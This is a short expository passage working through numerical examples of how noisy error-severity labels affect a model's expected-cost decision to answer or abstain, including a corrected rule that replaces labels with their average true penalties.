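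Even inaccurate severity labels can be better than none. Suppose 10% of a model's possible errors carry a penalty of 20 and the rest carry a penalty of 4, and the model's confidence is always 60%. If it applies the average penalty of 5.6 to every error, it answers every question and scores 0.54 units per question below the best policy. If it uses labels that are wrong 20% of the time, it scores 0.29 below. The labels would have to be wrong more than 37% of the time to do worse than using the average penalty.

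The advantage is smaller when errors with high penalties are common. If half of the errors carry a penalty of 20, the average penalty is 12 and a model using that average refuses every question, which loses only 0.5 units per question. Taking the labels at face value then does worse than using the average if more than 16% of the labels are wrong. Replacing each label with the average true penalty of the questions that carry it fixes this, as the corrected rule does for posts in a moderation queue. With 20% of labels wrong, questions labelled 4 have an average penalty of 7.2 and a threshold of 0.63. The model would refuse them too, so the noisy labels would do no worse than a single average.
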